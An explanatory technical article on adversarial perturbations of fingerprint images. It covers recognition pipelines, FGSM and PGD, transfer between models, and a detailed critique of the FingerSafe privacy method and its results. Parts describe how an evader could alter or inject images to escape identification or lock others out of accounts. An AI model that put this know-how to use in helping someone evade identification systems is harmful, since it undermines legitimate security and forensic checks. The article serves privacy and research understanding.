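# Adversarial perturbation of biometric structure: fingerprint ridges, palm lines and transfer between recognition models

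## What do fingerprint recognisers read, and what counts as an attack on them?

Fingerprint recognition identifies people by the pattern of fine ridges on their fingertips. Software now does most of this work. A phone compares a finger with a stored print before it unlocks, and a police force searches a crime-scene mark against a large collection of prints. Palmprint recognition works similarly, using the lines of the palm. In both cases, the software is called a recogniser, and it decides whose finger or palm an image shows, or whether two images match. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that can make a recogniser decide wrongly while people see roughly the same picture.

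Most studies of adversarial perturbations change whichever pixels most affect a given model. A smaller group, including the main fingerprint studies from 2022 and 2023, alters the structure that makes a print recognisable: the direction of its ridges, the points where they stop or fork, and the long creases of a palm. Some people would do this to avoid identification, and others to post a photograph of a hand without revealing the fingerprint.

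### Ridges, minutiae and the orientation field

A fingertip has raised ridges separated by valleys, and in most scans the ridges appear dark. Seen from a distance, the ridges form arches, loops or whorls. Close up, a ridge sometimes stops (a ridge ending) or splits in two (a bifurcation). These points are called minutiae, and a recogniser records the position and direction of each.

The orientation field maps the local ridge direction at every point of the print. Its angles run only from 0 to 180 degrees because a ridge has no front or back. Ordinary subtraction can therefore exaggerate the difference between two ridges. Ridges at 1 degree and 179 degrees are nearly parallel, but their angles differ by 178 degrees. Software commonly avoids this problem by doubling the angle and storing its cosine and sine, which gives nearly parallel ridges nearly equal values. The direction of a minutia,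 by contrast, covers the full 360 degrees because a ridge ends towards one side.

The third quantity is ridge frequency, the number of ridges per unit of distance. Cappelli writes in *Unleashing the Power of Simplicity* (2026) that researchers have treated orientation and frequency as fundamental since they first tried to clean up fingerprint images.

### One print, from finger to score

The first step in recognition is capture, which never produces the same image twice. Grosz, Engelsma and Jain (2020), in *White-Box Evaluation of Fingerprint Recognition Systems*, collected 3,421 prints while varying moisture, pressure and lighting. Volunteers who pressed as hard as they could raised the contact pressure from about 39 to 174 kilopascals. A wet finger can merge neighbouring ridges and erase all the minutiae in a patch of the print. Any recogniser therefore has to tolerate a lot of accidental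 change, and a perturbation has to either exceed that tolerance or change the image in a way the tolerance doesn't cover.

Photographs are harder still, because a finger in front of a camera can turn and tilt freely, which distorts the pattern in the image, and the contrast between ridge and valley is often poor. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Consistent Multi-Pose Generation of Contactless Fingerprints*, trained recognisers on synthetic photographs to cope with this. Their best equal error rates (the error rate at the setting where wrong rejections and wrong acceptances are equally common) were 2.26% on one set of finger photographs and 8.74% on another with many poses. Good recognisers stay below 1% on most sets of contact prints.

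The image then usually goes through an enhancement filter, a step that keeps ridge-like patterns and removes the rest. The classic choice is the Gabor filter, a small striped template. In Cappelli's version it has the form

$$g_{\theta,f}(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x_\theta^2+y_\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x_\theta),$$

where θ is the ridge orientation, f the ridge frequency, and x_θ and y_θ the distances across and along the ridges. The cosine draws the stripes and the exponential fades them out away from the centre. The width σ is 5/(12f), so for ridges nine pixels apart it comes to 3.75 pixels, and the template spans two or three ridges. Cappelli prepares 144 such templates, from 16 orientations and 9 frequencies. At each pixel the software looks up the estimated orientation and frequency, picks the nearest template and applies it.

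The filter mostly removes speckle with no consistent direction or spacing, including adversarial perturbations of that kind. But it depends on the orientation field. A wrong angle selects the wrong template, which may weaken a real ridge or draw a false one. Cappelli also built a neural network to replace the Gabor templates, and that network takes the estimated orientation field as an input too.

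The next step is feature extraction, and *Revisiting Handcrafted Minutiae Detection* (Cappelli, 2026) describes the traditional method. The software converts the enhanced image to pure black and white and thins every ridge to a line one pixel wide, called the skeleton. It then goes around the eight neighbours of each skeleton pixel and counts how often the value changes from background to ridge. A count of one marks a ridge ending, two an ordinary stretch of ridge, and three a bifurcation.

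A very small change can therefore produce new minutiae. A gap in one ridge creates two endings that face each other, and a bridge between two ridges creates two bifurcations. Dirt and scars do this too, so designers make extractors discount suspicious points, and anyone planting false minutiae has to get past these rules. For example, Cappelli's software lowers the quality score of minutiae that are close together. Under its default settings, two endings four pixels apart, with no other minutiae nearby, each keep about 52% of their score.

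In the last step, a minutiae matcher compares two prints. It looks for the shift and rotation that align the most points, allowing small mismatches because skin stretches, and converts the agreement into a score.

### Minutiae matchers and embeddings

Newer recognisers often skip the explicit list of points. Instead, a neural network turns the whole print into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training moves the embeddings of prints from the same finger closer together and those from different fingers further apart. To compare two prints, the recogniser computes the distance between their embeddings.

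A current example is the network in *AFID* (Oblak, Haraksim and Peer, 2026), which resizes a print to fit a square of 768 by 768 pixels and outputs a list of 768 numbers. It applies no enhancement filter and does not first rotate the finger upright. Comparing two such lists is orders of magnitude faster than matching two sets of minutiae, which matters when a police database holds millions of prints.

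Some recognisers still use minutiae. On NIST SD 27, a standard set of crime-scene marks, AFID ranked the right finger first in 67.6% of searches. Oblak and colleagues also quote 84.11% for LFR-Net, which combines minutiae descriptors with an embedding, though the two figures may come from different test conditions. *UoU* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose fingerprint model, describes how neural modules are replacing handcrafted stages one by one, while the older pipelines remain influential. Anyone who perturbs a print without knowing which recogniser will read it has to account for systems based on minutiae, systems based on embeddings, and hybrids of the two.

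A result in AFID suggests that embeddings may depend on the same ridge structure. Oblak and colleagues froze the trained network, attached small decoders to it, and recovered minutiae and ridge orientation about as well as dedicated tools do. However, the decoders took their input from the network's intermediate layers, not from the final embedding of 768 numbers. The result therefore shows that the structure is available inside the network, but not how far the final decision depends on it.

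### Thresholds and the two accept rates

Verification checks whether two prints come from the same finger, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches a whole database for a match to a print. Both use similarity scores, and verification needs a threshold above which the system accepts a match.

In an invented example, ten pairs of prints from the same finger score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.39 and 0.24. Ten pairs from different people score 0.55, 0.41, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The true accept rate is the share of the first group that the system accepts, and the false accept rate is the share of the second group that it wrongly accepts.

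| Threshold | True accept rate | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.45 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 0% |

No threshold here gives a 100% true accept rate and a 0% false accept rate, because the two groups overlap. The zero in the last row doesn't prove much, because ten pairs are too few to measure an error that happens once in a thousand comparisons. Real systems work at far stricter settings. On the crime-scene marks of SD 27, AFID accepted 70.49% of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 0.1%, and 56.56% when Oblak and colleagues lowered the false accept rate to 0.01%. On clean contact prints, it averaged 99.15% at the 0.1% setting. A true accept rate after an attack therefore means little without the rate on unaltered images and the false accept rate used to set the threshold.

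The threshold also determines how far a perturbation must move the score. At a threshold of 0.45, the genuine pair that scores 0.47 fails after losing 0.03, while the pair at 0.91 must lose nearly 0.5. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier.

In identification, the expected number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. At a false accept rate of 0.01%, a search against 10,000 strangers produces one false match on average. Forensic systems therefore usually return a ranked list for an examiner to check. An attacker evades such a search only if the true record falls below the part of the list that the examiner reads.

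*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for logging in. False match rate here means the false accept rate of single comparisons. The requirement covers zero-effort impostors, who simply present their own finger. A recogniser can meet it comfortably and still fail against someone who deliberately alters the image.

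### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

The clean image is x, the perturbation is δ and the altered image is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at grey level 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. Researchers often write this budget as 8/255.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, put the general problem as finding the δ within the budget that changes the model's output most. For a recogniser that uses embeddings, the output is the list of features F(x), and a natural measure of change is the cosine distance

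$$D(x') = 1-\frac{F(x)\cdot F(x')}{\lVert F(x)\rVert\,\lVert F(x')\rVert},$$

where x′ is any altered version of x. It equals 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they turn apart. Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, use this loss in place of the one that attacks on object classifiers use. Those attacks push an image out of its class, but a deployed recogniser has no fixed set of classes, because new people keep enrolling.

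The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla D(x_0)\big).$$

The gradient ∇D gives the direction and rate at which the distance changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient value and moves every pixel up or down by the full budget, ε. To a first approximation, this increases the distance by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. An image of 768 by 768 pixels has 589,824 pixels whose contributions add up, whereas those from random noise of the same size would mostly cancel. A change too faint to notice can therefore move the features a long way.

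At the clean image x, D is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction to follow. The starting point x₀ for computing the gradient is therefore a copy of x with a little random noise added.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller moves:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla D(x_t)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, perhaps one grey level, and Π_ε is the projection, which clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range 0 to 255. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved path that a single step would miss. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, this version uses gradient ascent because the aim is to increase the distance.

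Deb and colleagues demonstrate both methods against ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser, using one photograph of a face. ArcFace counted two images as the same person if their similarity was above 0.36, the threshold for a false accept rate of 0.1%. FGSM reduced the similarity between the photograph and its altered copy to 0.27, and PGD reduced it to 0.12, with changes that were easier to see. This single example does not show how often either method succeeds on faces or fingerprints.

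FGSM and PGD in this form are pixel-level attacks because D has no term for ridges. A structural attack can add a term for ridge direction to the loss and keep the same pixel budget, or it can move parts of the pattern. Moving a ridge halfway to its neighbour turns dark pixels light, a change of far more than 8 grey levels, but the image still looks like a fingerprint, so a pixel budget is a poor measure of how visible such a change is.

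### What the perturber knows

Both formulas need the gradient, and so they need the model. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this white-box access: full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack the perturber knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit images and see the results. Grey-box covers the cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the trained weights. (Grosz and colleagues use "white-box" in another sense, for testing each stage of a recogniser separately.)

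One black-box attack queries the system repeatedly and estimates the gradient from its outputs. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is still a lot for a login system. The NIST login rules allow five consecutive failed attempts before a delay of at least 30 seconds, and no more than 50 consecutive failures in total. If the system also checks for fake fingers, those limits rise to ten and 100. An outsider presumably can't query a police database at all.

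The remaining option is transfer. The perturber computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, to which they have full white-box access, and hopes that it also works on the target model they want to defeat. Success is not guaranteed, because the gradient is computed from the surrogate and the target may respond to different details. Using varied surrogates helps. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes a method by Zhou and colleagues that collects several versions of a face model from training runs with different starting weights, which improved transfer considerably.

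### Two people with a reason to perturb a print

The first attacker is the evader, who wants a search to miss their record. Deb and colleagues call this obfuscation. They distinguish it from impersonation, where the altered image has to match one chosen victim. Obfuscation is generally easier, since any sufficiently different set of features will do, but the evader still needs a way to get the altered image into the system. Deb and colleagues describe replacing the captured image before it reaches the matcher, or planting altered images among the enrolled ones. The second method would also let an outsider lock somebody else out of their account or benefits.

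The second person has posted, or is about to post, a photograph that shows their fingertips. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) address this case in *Hierarchical Perceptual Noise Injection for Social Media Fingerprint Privacy Protection*. They cite earlier work that extracted prints from pictures taken three metres away, and they point out that people cannot change their fingerprints after a leak. Their system, FingerSafe, alters the photograph before the owner uploads it, within a budget of 8/255. One part of its loss is the Euclidean distance between the clean and the altered features, which plays the same role as D above. Their experiments measure how well a protected image resists recognition, but do not estimate how often thieves take prints from photographs.

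The two people have the same mathematical goal, an image whose features no longer match its owner's, but they are on opposite sides socially, so the words "attack" and "defence" swap meanings.

| | Evading identification | Protecting a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Who alters the image | The person the system is looking for | The owner of the finger |
| Who runs the recogniser | Police, a border agency, an employer | A fingerprint thief |
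| A low true accept rate means | The system has failed | The protection has worked |
| A filter that removes the perturbation is | A defence | An attack on the protection |

The last row causes the most confusion in this literature. An enhancement filter that removes adversarial noise helps the border agency, but a thief can use the same filter to remove the owner's protection.

The owner also has a harder job than an evader, who may need to beat only one system once. The owner's picture has to defeat every recogniser that a thief might try, including ones that do not exist yet, and it can't be changed once others have copied it. Li and colleagues accept this standard and count the protection as failed if a thief succeeds with any single model. The owner therefore needs transfer between models, which is merely useful to an evader with inside knowledge. This requirement also makes an adaptive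 test, in which the opponent knows the method and adjusts to it, especially demanding for privacy tools.

### Fake fingers are a separate problem

Someone can also fool a fingerprint reader with a moulded or printed copy of a finger. This is called a presentation attack, because the attacker presents an object to the sensor. An adversarial perturbation of the kind described here exists in the image file, so an attacker has to insert it after the sensor or alter a stored image. The NIST login rules treat the two separately. They recommend presentation attack detection for fingerprints, with fewer than 7% of fakes accepted in testing, and deal with inserted images through checks that the sensor and its connection are genuine.

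The two problems overlap when a print is recovered from a photograph, because the thief may use it to make a fake finger. FingerSafe is meant to spoil the print in the photograph. Li and colleagues tested it by comparing protected images with clean ones in software, so the test did not include the mould, material and sensor that a real fake would involve.

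## How can noise be aimed at the direction of fingerprint ridges?

Enhancement filters remove much of the noise that FGSM and PGD add. FingerSafe, the photograph-protection tool from Li and colleagues, keeps the PGD loop but adds the orientation field as a second target. Most recognisers depend on ridges, and software can calculate ridge direction without a trained model. If noise disrupts that calculation, the ridges that a filter extracts should also be wrong.

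Li and colleagues first released the method in 2022, and a journal version followed in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2024. The 2022 text builds it around a single quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{adv}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_O+\gamma\,\mathcal L_C .$$

The first term falls as the protected image's features move away from those of the original, and the second falls as the ridge directions turn. The third rises as the noise becomes easier to see. The weights λ and γ balance the three terms. The second term is new, and it requires a differentiable formula for ridge direction.

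### From brightness to ridge direction

Brightness changes quickly across a ridge and hardly at all along it. At each pixel, the image gradient (G_x, G_y) measures how fast the grey level rises to the right and upwards, and the ridge runs at right angles to it. A single pixel's gradient is a poor guide to ridge direction because, as Bazen and Gerez (2002) point out in *Systematic Methods for the Computation of the Directional Fields and Singular Points*, gradients describe the image at the scale of pixels, while the orientation field describes a much coarser pattern. The software therefore has to average gradients over a neighbourhood.

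Doubling every gradient's angle before averaging prevents gradients on opposite sides of a ridge from cancelling. On one side of a dark vertical ridge the gradient points left, and on the other side it points right, so without doubling the two add up to zero. Doubling turns 0 and 180 degrees into 0 and 360 degrees, which are the same direction, so the gradients reinforce each other. Gradients at 0 and 90 degrees become 0 and 180 and cancel, as they should, because they indicate perpendicular ridges.

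Squaring a complex number does the doubling without any trigonometry:

$$(G_x+iG_y)^2=(G_x^2-G_y^2)+i\,(2G_xG_y).$$

Squaring the gradient (3, 4) as a complex number gives (−7, 24), and squaring its opposite, (−3, −4), gives the same result. Squaring also turns a length of 5 into 25, which gives steep edges more weight in the average than faint ones.

A least-squares argument leads to the same place. Suppose all the ridges in a small window W run at angle θ. The gradients there should then have no component along θ, and the squared error of that assumption is

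$$E(\theta)=\sum_W\big(G_x\cos\theta+G_y\sin\theta\big)^2 .$$

Write G_xx, G_yy and G_xy for the sums of G_x², G_y² and G_xG_y over the window. Expanding the square gives

$$E(\theta)=\tfrac12(G_{xx}+G_{yy})+\tfrac12\big[(G_{xx}-G_{yy})\cos2\theta+2G_{xy}\sin2\theta\big].$$

Only the bracket depends on θ. It is the dot product of the unit vector (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) with the vector (G_xx − G_yy, 2G_xy), which is the sum of the squared gradients. A dot product is smallest when its two vectors point in opposite directions, so 2θ must equal the angle of the second vector plus 180 degrees. Halving gives the estimate:

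$$\theta=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{atan2}\big(2G_{xy},\;G_{xx}-G_{yy}\big)+\tfrac{\pi}{2}.$$

Bazen and Gerez also proved that principal component analysis gives the same answer. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and the ridge is perpendicular to that direction.

The same sums show how far to trust the result. Coherence, defined as

$$C=\frac{\sqrt{(G_{xx}-G_{yy})^2+4G_{xy}^2}}{G_{xx}+G_{yy}},$$

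is 1 when all the gradients in the window are parallel and 0 when they spread evenly over all directions.

FingerSafe computes the gradients with 7-by-7-pixel filters and averages their squares with a 31-by-31-pixel Gaussian window. If ridges lie nine pixels apart, the window spans about three of them. Each direction value therefore depends on a 37-by-37-pixel patch, and many small changes in that patch can add up.

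The gradient method is old but still performs well. In *Exploring the Power of Simplicity*, Cappelli (2024) tested a simple version that outperformed every other local method on public benchmarks and rivalled much more complicated methods. Cappelli's small neural network was even more accurate. A thief's software might well compute ridge direction much as FingerSafe does, or it might use a network that responds differently to the same noise.

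### The missing signs in the printed formula

Li and colleagues print the direction estimate with an ordinary arctangent:

$$\phi=\tfrac12\tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{2G_{xy}}{G_{xx}-G_{yy}}\right)+\frac{\pi}{2}.$$

The division loses the signs of the two numbers, because two negative numbers give the same ratio as two positive ones. In the least-squares problem, the ratio fixes tan 2θ, which is the same for two directions at right angles. One direction gives the smallest error E and the other gives the largest, and an ordinary arctangent of the ratio can't determine which is which.

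The arctangent's output always lies between −90 and 90 degrees, so φ lies between 45 and 135 degrees. For horizontal ridges, all the gradients are vertical, so G_xy is zero and G_xx − G_yy is negative. The ratio is then zero, and the formula returns 90 degrees, the angle for vertical ridges.

Working code needs the two-argument arctangent, atan2, which takes the numerator and denominator separately and uses their signs to return an angle anywhere on the full circle. Bazen and Gerez write out the sign cases by hand. Cappelli uses atan2, as do Thai and Kovesi (2003) in *RIDGEORIENT*, a short program whose formula otherwise matches FingerSafe's.

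The ordinary arctangent would cause less error in FingerSafe than in a normal recogniser. FingerSafe compares the ridge direction before and after the noise, so if both estimates are wrong by 90 degrees, the error cancels. Ridges near 45 or 135 degrees are the exception. If noise turns a ridge from 46 to 44 degrees, the printed formula returns 46 before and 134 after. The two-degree turn is then counted as 88 degrees, and the loss indicates near-perfect protection for a ridge that has hardly moved. Li and colleagues may only have used a common shorthand, but anyone who codes the formula literally will get this error.

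### A loss that peaks at a right angle

With φ for the clean image and φ_adv for the protected one, the orientation loss is

$$\mathcal L_O=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\big|\sin(\phi_{adv}^{h,w}-\phi^{h,w})\big| ,$$

where H and W are the height and width of the image. The minus sign makes the loss fall as the directions separate.

Ridges at 1 and 179 degrees are nearly parallel, but subtracting their angles gives 178 degrees. Taking the sine of the difference solves this problem, because sin 178° is only 0.035, the same as sin 2°. The sine reaches its maximum of 1 at 90 degrees, which is as far apart as two lines without arrowheads can be. If we plot each direction as a point on a circle of radius 1, at twice its angle, the straight-line distance between two points is twice this sine.

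Because of the curve's shape, modest turns over a wide area lower the loss more than sharp turns over a small one. Turning every ridge by 30 degrees lowers the loss by 0.5, while turning only a third of the print by 90 degrees lowers it by 0.33.

A weakness of the formula is that it counts every pixel equally, however clear the ridges are. *Advancing Toward Robust and Scalable Fingerprint Orientation Estimation*, a 2020 survey of orientation methods, notes that gradient-based estimates fail in noisy areas where the gradient is close to zero. The estimated direction there is nearly arbitrary, and a tiny change can swing it by 90 degrees, so the optimiser can lower the loss in patches that never held usable ridges. In their own photographs, Li and colleagues confined the noise to the segmented fingertip, which excludes the background but not faint patches on the finger. Weighting each pixel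 by its coherence would be an obvious fix, and Thai and Kovesi's program already returns a similar reliability score for each pixel.

### Feature distance and visible contrast

L_O contains nothing about how a recogniser responds to a turned ridge. The first term supplies that for one model, the surrogate:

$$\mathcal L_{adv}=-\lVert F(x_{adv})-F(x)\rVert_2 .$$

This is an ordinary pixel-level term, the negative of the feature distance. On its own it would mostly exploit the peculiarities of one network, so FingerSafe pairs it with a term that doesn't involve a network.

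The third term is there for the people who look at the photograph. Li and colleagues base it on a model of cells in the retina and the early visual pathway, which respond to the difference between a small spot and its surroundings:

$$\omega=\frac{\mathcal G_c*x-\mathcal G_s*x}{\mathcal G_c*x+\mathcal G_s*x}.$$

The star means that the filter slides over the image and takes a weighted sum at each pixel. The centre filter G_c has a radius of 2 pixels. The surround filter G_s has a radius of 4 pixels and 85% of the centre's total weight. Dividing by the sum keeps ω unchanged when the brightness of the whole picture doubles, which imitates how eyes adapt to light. In any flat grey area, ω is 0.15/1.85, or about 0.081. It is higher at spots brighter than their surroundings and lower at darker ones.

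The loss compares ω before and after the noise:

$$\mathcal L_C=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((\omega_{adv}^{h,w}-\omega^{h,w})\,\psi_{adv}^{h,w}\big).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the loss counts only the places where ω has risen. For example, if faint stripes on a flat grey background are nine pixels apart and vary by 8 grey levels either side of 128, ω is about 0.095 at their brightest and 0.066 at their darkest. The loss penalises only the bright stripes, although a person would presumably notice both.

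The factor ψ is an attention map that varies the strength of the penalty across the image. Ridges are themselves a form of local contrast, so a strict penalty everywhere would forbid the very changes that L_O needs. To build the map, FingerSafe takes the image's frequency spectrum, subtracts a smoothed copy of its logarithm and transforms the remainder back. This highlights regions that differ from the general pattern of the picture. (The paper defines the amplitude of the spectrum as its real part, which can't be meant literally, since real parts are often negative and the next step takes a logarithm.)

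### The update loop

Each round begins with the current version of the image. FingerSafe estimates its ridge directions, contrast and attention map, calculates the three losses against the clean image, and works out how each pixel affects their weighted sum. It then moves every pixel one small step in the direction that lowers the sum:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\,\nabla\big(\mathcal L_{adv}+\lambda\mathcal L_O+\gamma\mathcal L_C\big)\Big).$$

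The symbols mean the same as in PGD, and the loop runs for at most 20 steps. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying all three terms by ten would change nothing, but their relative sizes matter. If brightening a pixel would turn a ridge but also make the noise more visible, the pixel changes in whichever direction improves the term with the steeper weighted slope.

The paper's Algorithm 1 has a plus sign where this formula has a minus. That must be a mistake, because the paper's objective is to minimise the sum. With a plus, the loop would pull the features and ridge directions back towards the original and increase visible contrast. Dropping the minus signs inside L_adv and L_O wouldn't fix this. The loop would then push the features and directions away from the original, as intended, but it would still increase L_C, which is a penalty.

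The printed algorithm omits two more details. The first is a little random noise at the start. The algorithm starts exactly at the clean image, where all the differences are zero and standard software returns a zero gradient for each of the three losses, so the image would never change. Adding the noise solves this, as it does for FGSM. The second is the clipping step, without which 20 steps of one grey level could move a pixel by 20 levels. Readers who know PGD would add both automatically.

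The other slip is in the weights. The method section and the caption to a later table set λ to 100 and γ to 500, but the implementation details swap the two values. The first pair is almost certainly right, because Li and colleagues tested λ at 100 and γ at 500 when they varied the weights, but never λ at 500 or γ at 100. Anyone who repeats the work with the swapped values would make the contrast penalty 25 times weaker relative to the orientation loss, which would probably leave the noise easier to see.

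The extra terms need only smoothing filters and Fourier transforms, so they add little computation. Protecting one image took 3.69 seconds on average, compared with 2.21 seconds for plain PGD.

### How far can eight grey levels turn a ridge?

The formula for ridge direction is enough to calculate a rough answer by hand. In this invented example, which is not from the FingerSafe paper, the ridges are vertical and nine pixels apart. Their brightness follows a sine wave of amplitude A, so it varies by A grey levels either side of the average. The noise is a second sine wave with the same spacing and an amplitude of 8, and its stripes run at 45 degrees to the ridges.

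Each pattern contributes to the sum of squared gradients in proportion to the square of its amplitude, at twice the angle of its gradient. The ridges have horizontal gradients, so their contribution points along 0 degrees with length A². The gradients of the noise lie at 45 degrees, so its contribution points along 90 degrees with length 8² = 64. The products of the two patterns largely average out over a window that spans several stripes. The total is the vector (A², 64), and half its angle is the turn in the estimated direction:

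$$\text{turn}=\tfrac12\arctan\!\left(\frac{64}{A^2}\right).$$

For faint ridges with an amplitude of 12, this angle is ½·arctan(64/144), or about 12 degrees. For strong ridges with an amplitude of 60, the same noise gives an angle of about half a degree.

| Ridge amplitude (grey levels) | Turn in estimated direction | Sine of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30° | 0.50 |
| 12 | 12° | 0.21 |
| 24 | 3.2° | 0.06 |
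| 60 | 0.5° | 0.01 |

The last column shows how much the noise lowers L_O if the whole print looks like this. Except for the faintest ridges, doubling the ridge amplitude cuts the turn to about a quarter.

The stripes in the example are not the best possible noise. At this spacing, sinusoidal noise works best at about 58 degrees to the 12-level ridges, where it turns them by 13 degrees. Stripes that jump between +8 and −8 use more of the budget than a sine wave. Their main component has an amplitude of about 10, and at 45 degrees it alone turns the 12-level ridges by about 18 degrees. Noise can also redraw a patch of ridges at a slightly different angle instead of laying new stripes across it. For 60-level ridges in a patch 30 pixels wide, the budget allows a turn of about 0.7 degrees. An optimiser can combine such methods, so the table gives the rough scale of the turns, not an upper limit.

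Noise stripes perpendicular to the ridges lower the coherence of the direction estimate without turning it, as long as their amplitude is below that of the ridges. Once their amplitude is higher, the estimate flips by 90 degrees, the largest change that L_O can reward. With sinusoidal noise and a budget of 8, this is possible only where the ridge amplitude is below 8. The estimate is also easier to disturb where the ridges curve sharply, such as at the core of a loop. The gradients in the window already point in different directions there, so their sum is short and a small addition turns it further.

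The software may still rate the ridge direction as reliable after a turn of 12 degrees. In the 12-level example, Thai and Kovesi's reliability score is about 0.86, above the threshold of about 0.5 suggested in their program's notes.

But the same turn would not hide the print from an enhancement filter either. A Gabor template of the size Cappelli uses, turned 12 degrees away from the ridges, still passes them at about 86% of full strength. It passes the noise stripes at about 33%, compared with 13% for a correctly aligned template. The true ridges would still be nearly four times as strong as the noise. If FingerSafe defeats a recogniser that filters its input, the noise presumably has a much larger effect in the faintest areas, or adds false ridges that the filter keeps, since a small, uniform turn like this one is unlikely to be the reason.

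Photographs have more of those faint areas than scans do. Pandey, Jawade and Setlur (2025), in *Ridgeformer*, list reduced contrast between ridges and valleys among the main difficulties of reading prints without contact. *A Robust Algorithm for Contactless Fingerprint Enhancement and Matching* (2024) describes the contrast as much less distinct than in contact prints, although the photographs have less noise and fewer broken ridges. The amplitudes of 12 and 60 represent these two situations but were not measured from either.

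A thief can't undo the damage by raising the contrast of a protected photograph. Multiplying the contrast by five raises the ridges from 12 levels to 60 and the noise from 8 to 40, so the estimated ridge direction stays 12 degrees off. The error depends on how strong the ridges were when the noise was added. Faint ridges are therefore both harder to read in a photograph and easier to protect than ridges in a sharp close-up with strong side lighting would be.

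Altering a stored scan to avoid identification is harder. Li and colleagues tested FingerSafe on photographs of fingers, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would work on scans with the same noise limit. To turn 60-level ridges by 12 degrees with the stripes in the example, the noise would need an amplitude of 40 grey levels, five times FingerSafe's limit.

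## How well does ridge-direction noise work on recognisers it was not built on?

Eight grey levels of noise can noticeably change the direction of faint ridges but have little effect on the direction of strong ones. Even so, in experiments published by Li and colleagues in 2022, FingerSafe defeated nearly every recogniser in the laboratory, including several that were not used to compute the noise. It did much worse on photographs that had passed through Twitter or Facebook.

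### The photographs and the rival tools

Most of the tests use finger photographs of 336 people from the HKPolyU database. The originals are greyscale, so Li and colleagues colourised them with software to make them look more like pictures on social media. In each test, a thief compares a protected photograph with the owner's clean print, using a recogniser trained only on clean prints.

The verification results are true accept rates, which Li and colleagues preferred to plain accuracy because a system that rejects every pair and one that accepts every pair can both be right half the time. Their tables don't give the false accept rate, so it is unclear how strict the thresholds were. The identification results show how often the recogniser picked the right person.

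The recognisers include three standard image networks with different designs: ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. Li and colleagues usually computed the noise on ResNet50, and they compared FingerSafe with five other methods at the same budget of 8/255:

- PGD is the plain pixel-level attack.
- Unlearnable Examples adds noise that makes a picture useless for training a recogniser. Its designers did not intend it to fool a recogniser that has already finished training.
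- Fawkes, a tool for face photographs, changes a network's features as much as possible.
- LowKey, also for faces, computes its noise on several networks at once and takes a smoothed copy of the picture into account, so that the noise survives blurring.
- Malhotra, Chhabra and colleagues (2020), in *On Privacy Preserving Anonymization of Finger-selfies*, developed the only earlier method for photographs of fingers.

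The noise from Malhotra and colleagues makes a photograph slightly resemble strangers' prints. It raises the photograph's match scores against five of these prints towards 0.5, the threshold for a match, which should weaken the match with the owner. Invisible noise reduced the accuracy of their own matching network only from 89.09% to 75.76%, while visible distortion reduced it to 55.47%, not much better than chance. They expected the invisible noise to fool only neural networks and suggested visible distortion against minutiae extractors. They left enhancement filters for future work.

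### Bare networks, filters and minutiae

The table gives true accept rates for three targets. The surrogate is always a ResNet50 without an enhancement filter. HG and MHS are enhancement methods from earlier research on finger photographs.

| Target recogniser | Clean | PGD | Best rival | FingerSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, no filter | 93.28% | 43.28% | 15.30% (Fawkes) | 3.86% |
| ResNet50 behind the HG filter | 88.06% | 82.90% | 73.51% (Fawkes) | 4.60% |
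| Minutiae matcher behind the MHS filter | 89.63% | 70.73% | 68.16% (Malhotra and colleagues) | 4.88% |

On InceptionV3, FingerSafe leads Fawkes by 11 percentage points, its largest lead over a rival with the same surrogate in transfer between bare networks. On DenseNet121, plain PGD already cut the true accept rate from 96.39% to 3.36%, which left little room for improvement, and FingerSafe cut it to 1.62%. LowKey's rate on InceptionV3 was 11.57%, better than Fawkes but worse than FingerSafe, which used only ResNet50 as a surrogate. The table leaves LowKey out of that row because it used all three networks as surrogates, including InceptionV3 itself.

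FingerSafe's advantage over other methods is far larger when the recogniser extracts ridges first. Under PGD, ResNet50 alone had a true accept rate of 3.48%. Adding the HG filter raised it to 82.90%, close to the 88.06% for clean photographs, so the filter removed nearly all the protection. Under FingerSafe, the same filter raised the rate only from 0% to 4.60%. With the MHS filter, the rate was 5.85% for FingerSafe and 59.33% for the best competing method. The orientation term seems to be responsible for FingerSafe's advantage, because when Li and colleagues left it out, identification with the MHS filter rose from 0.74% to 25%, about the same as for the best competing method.

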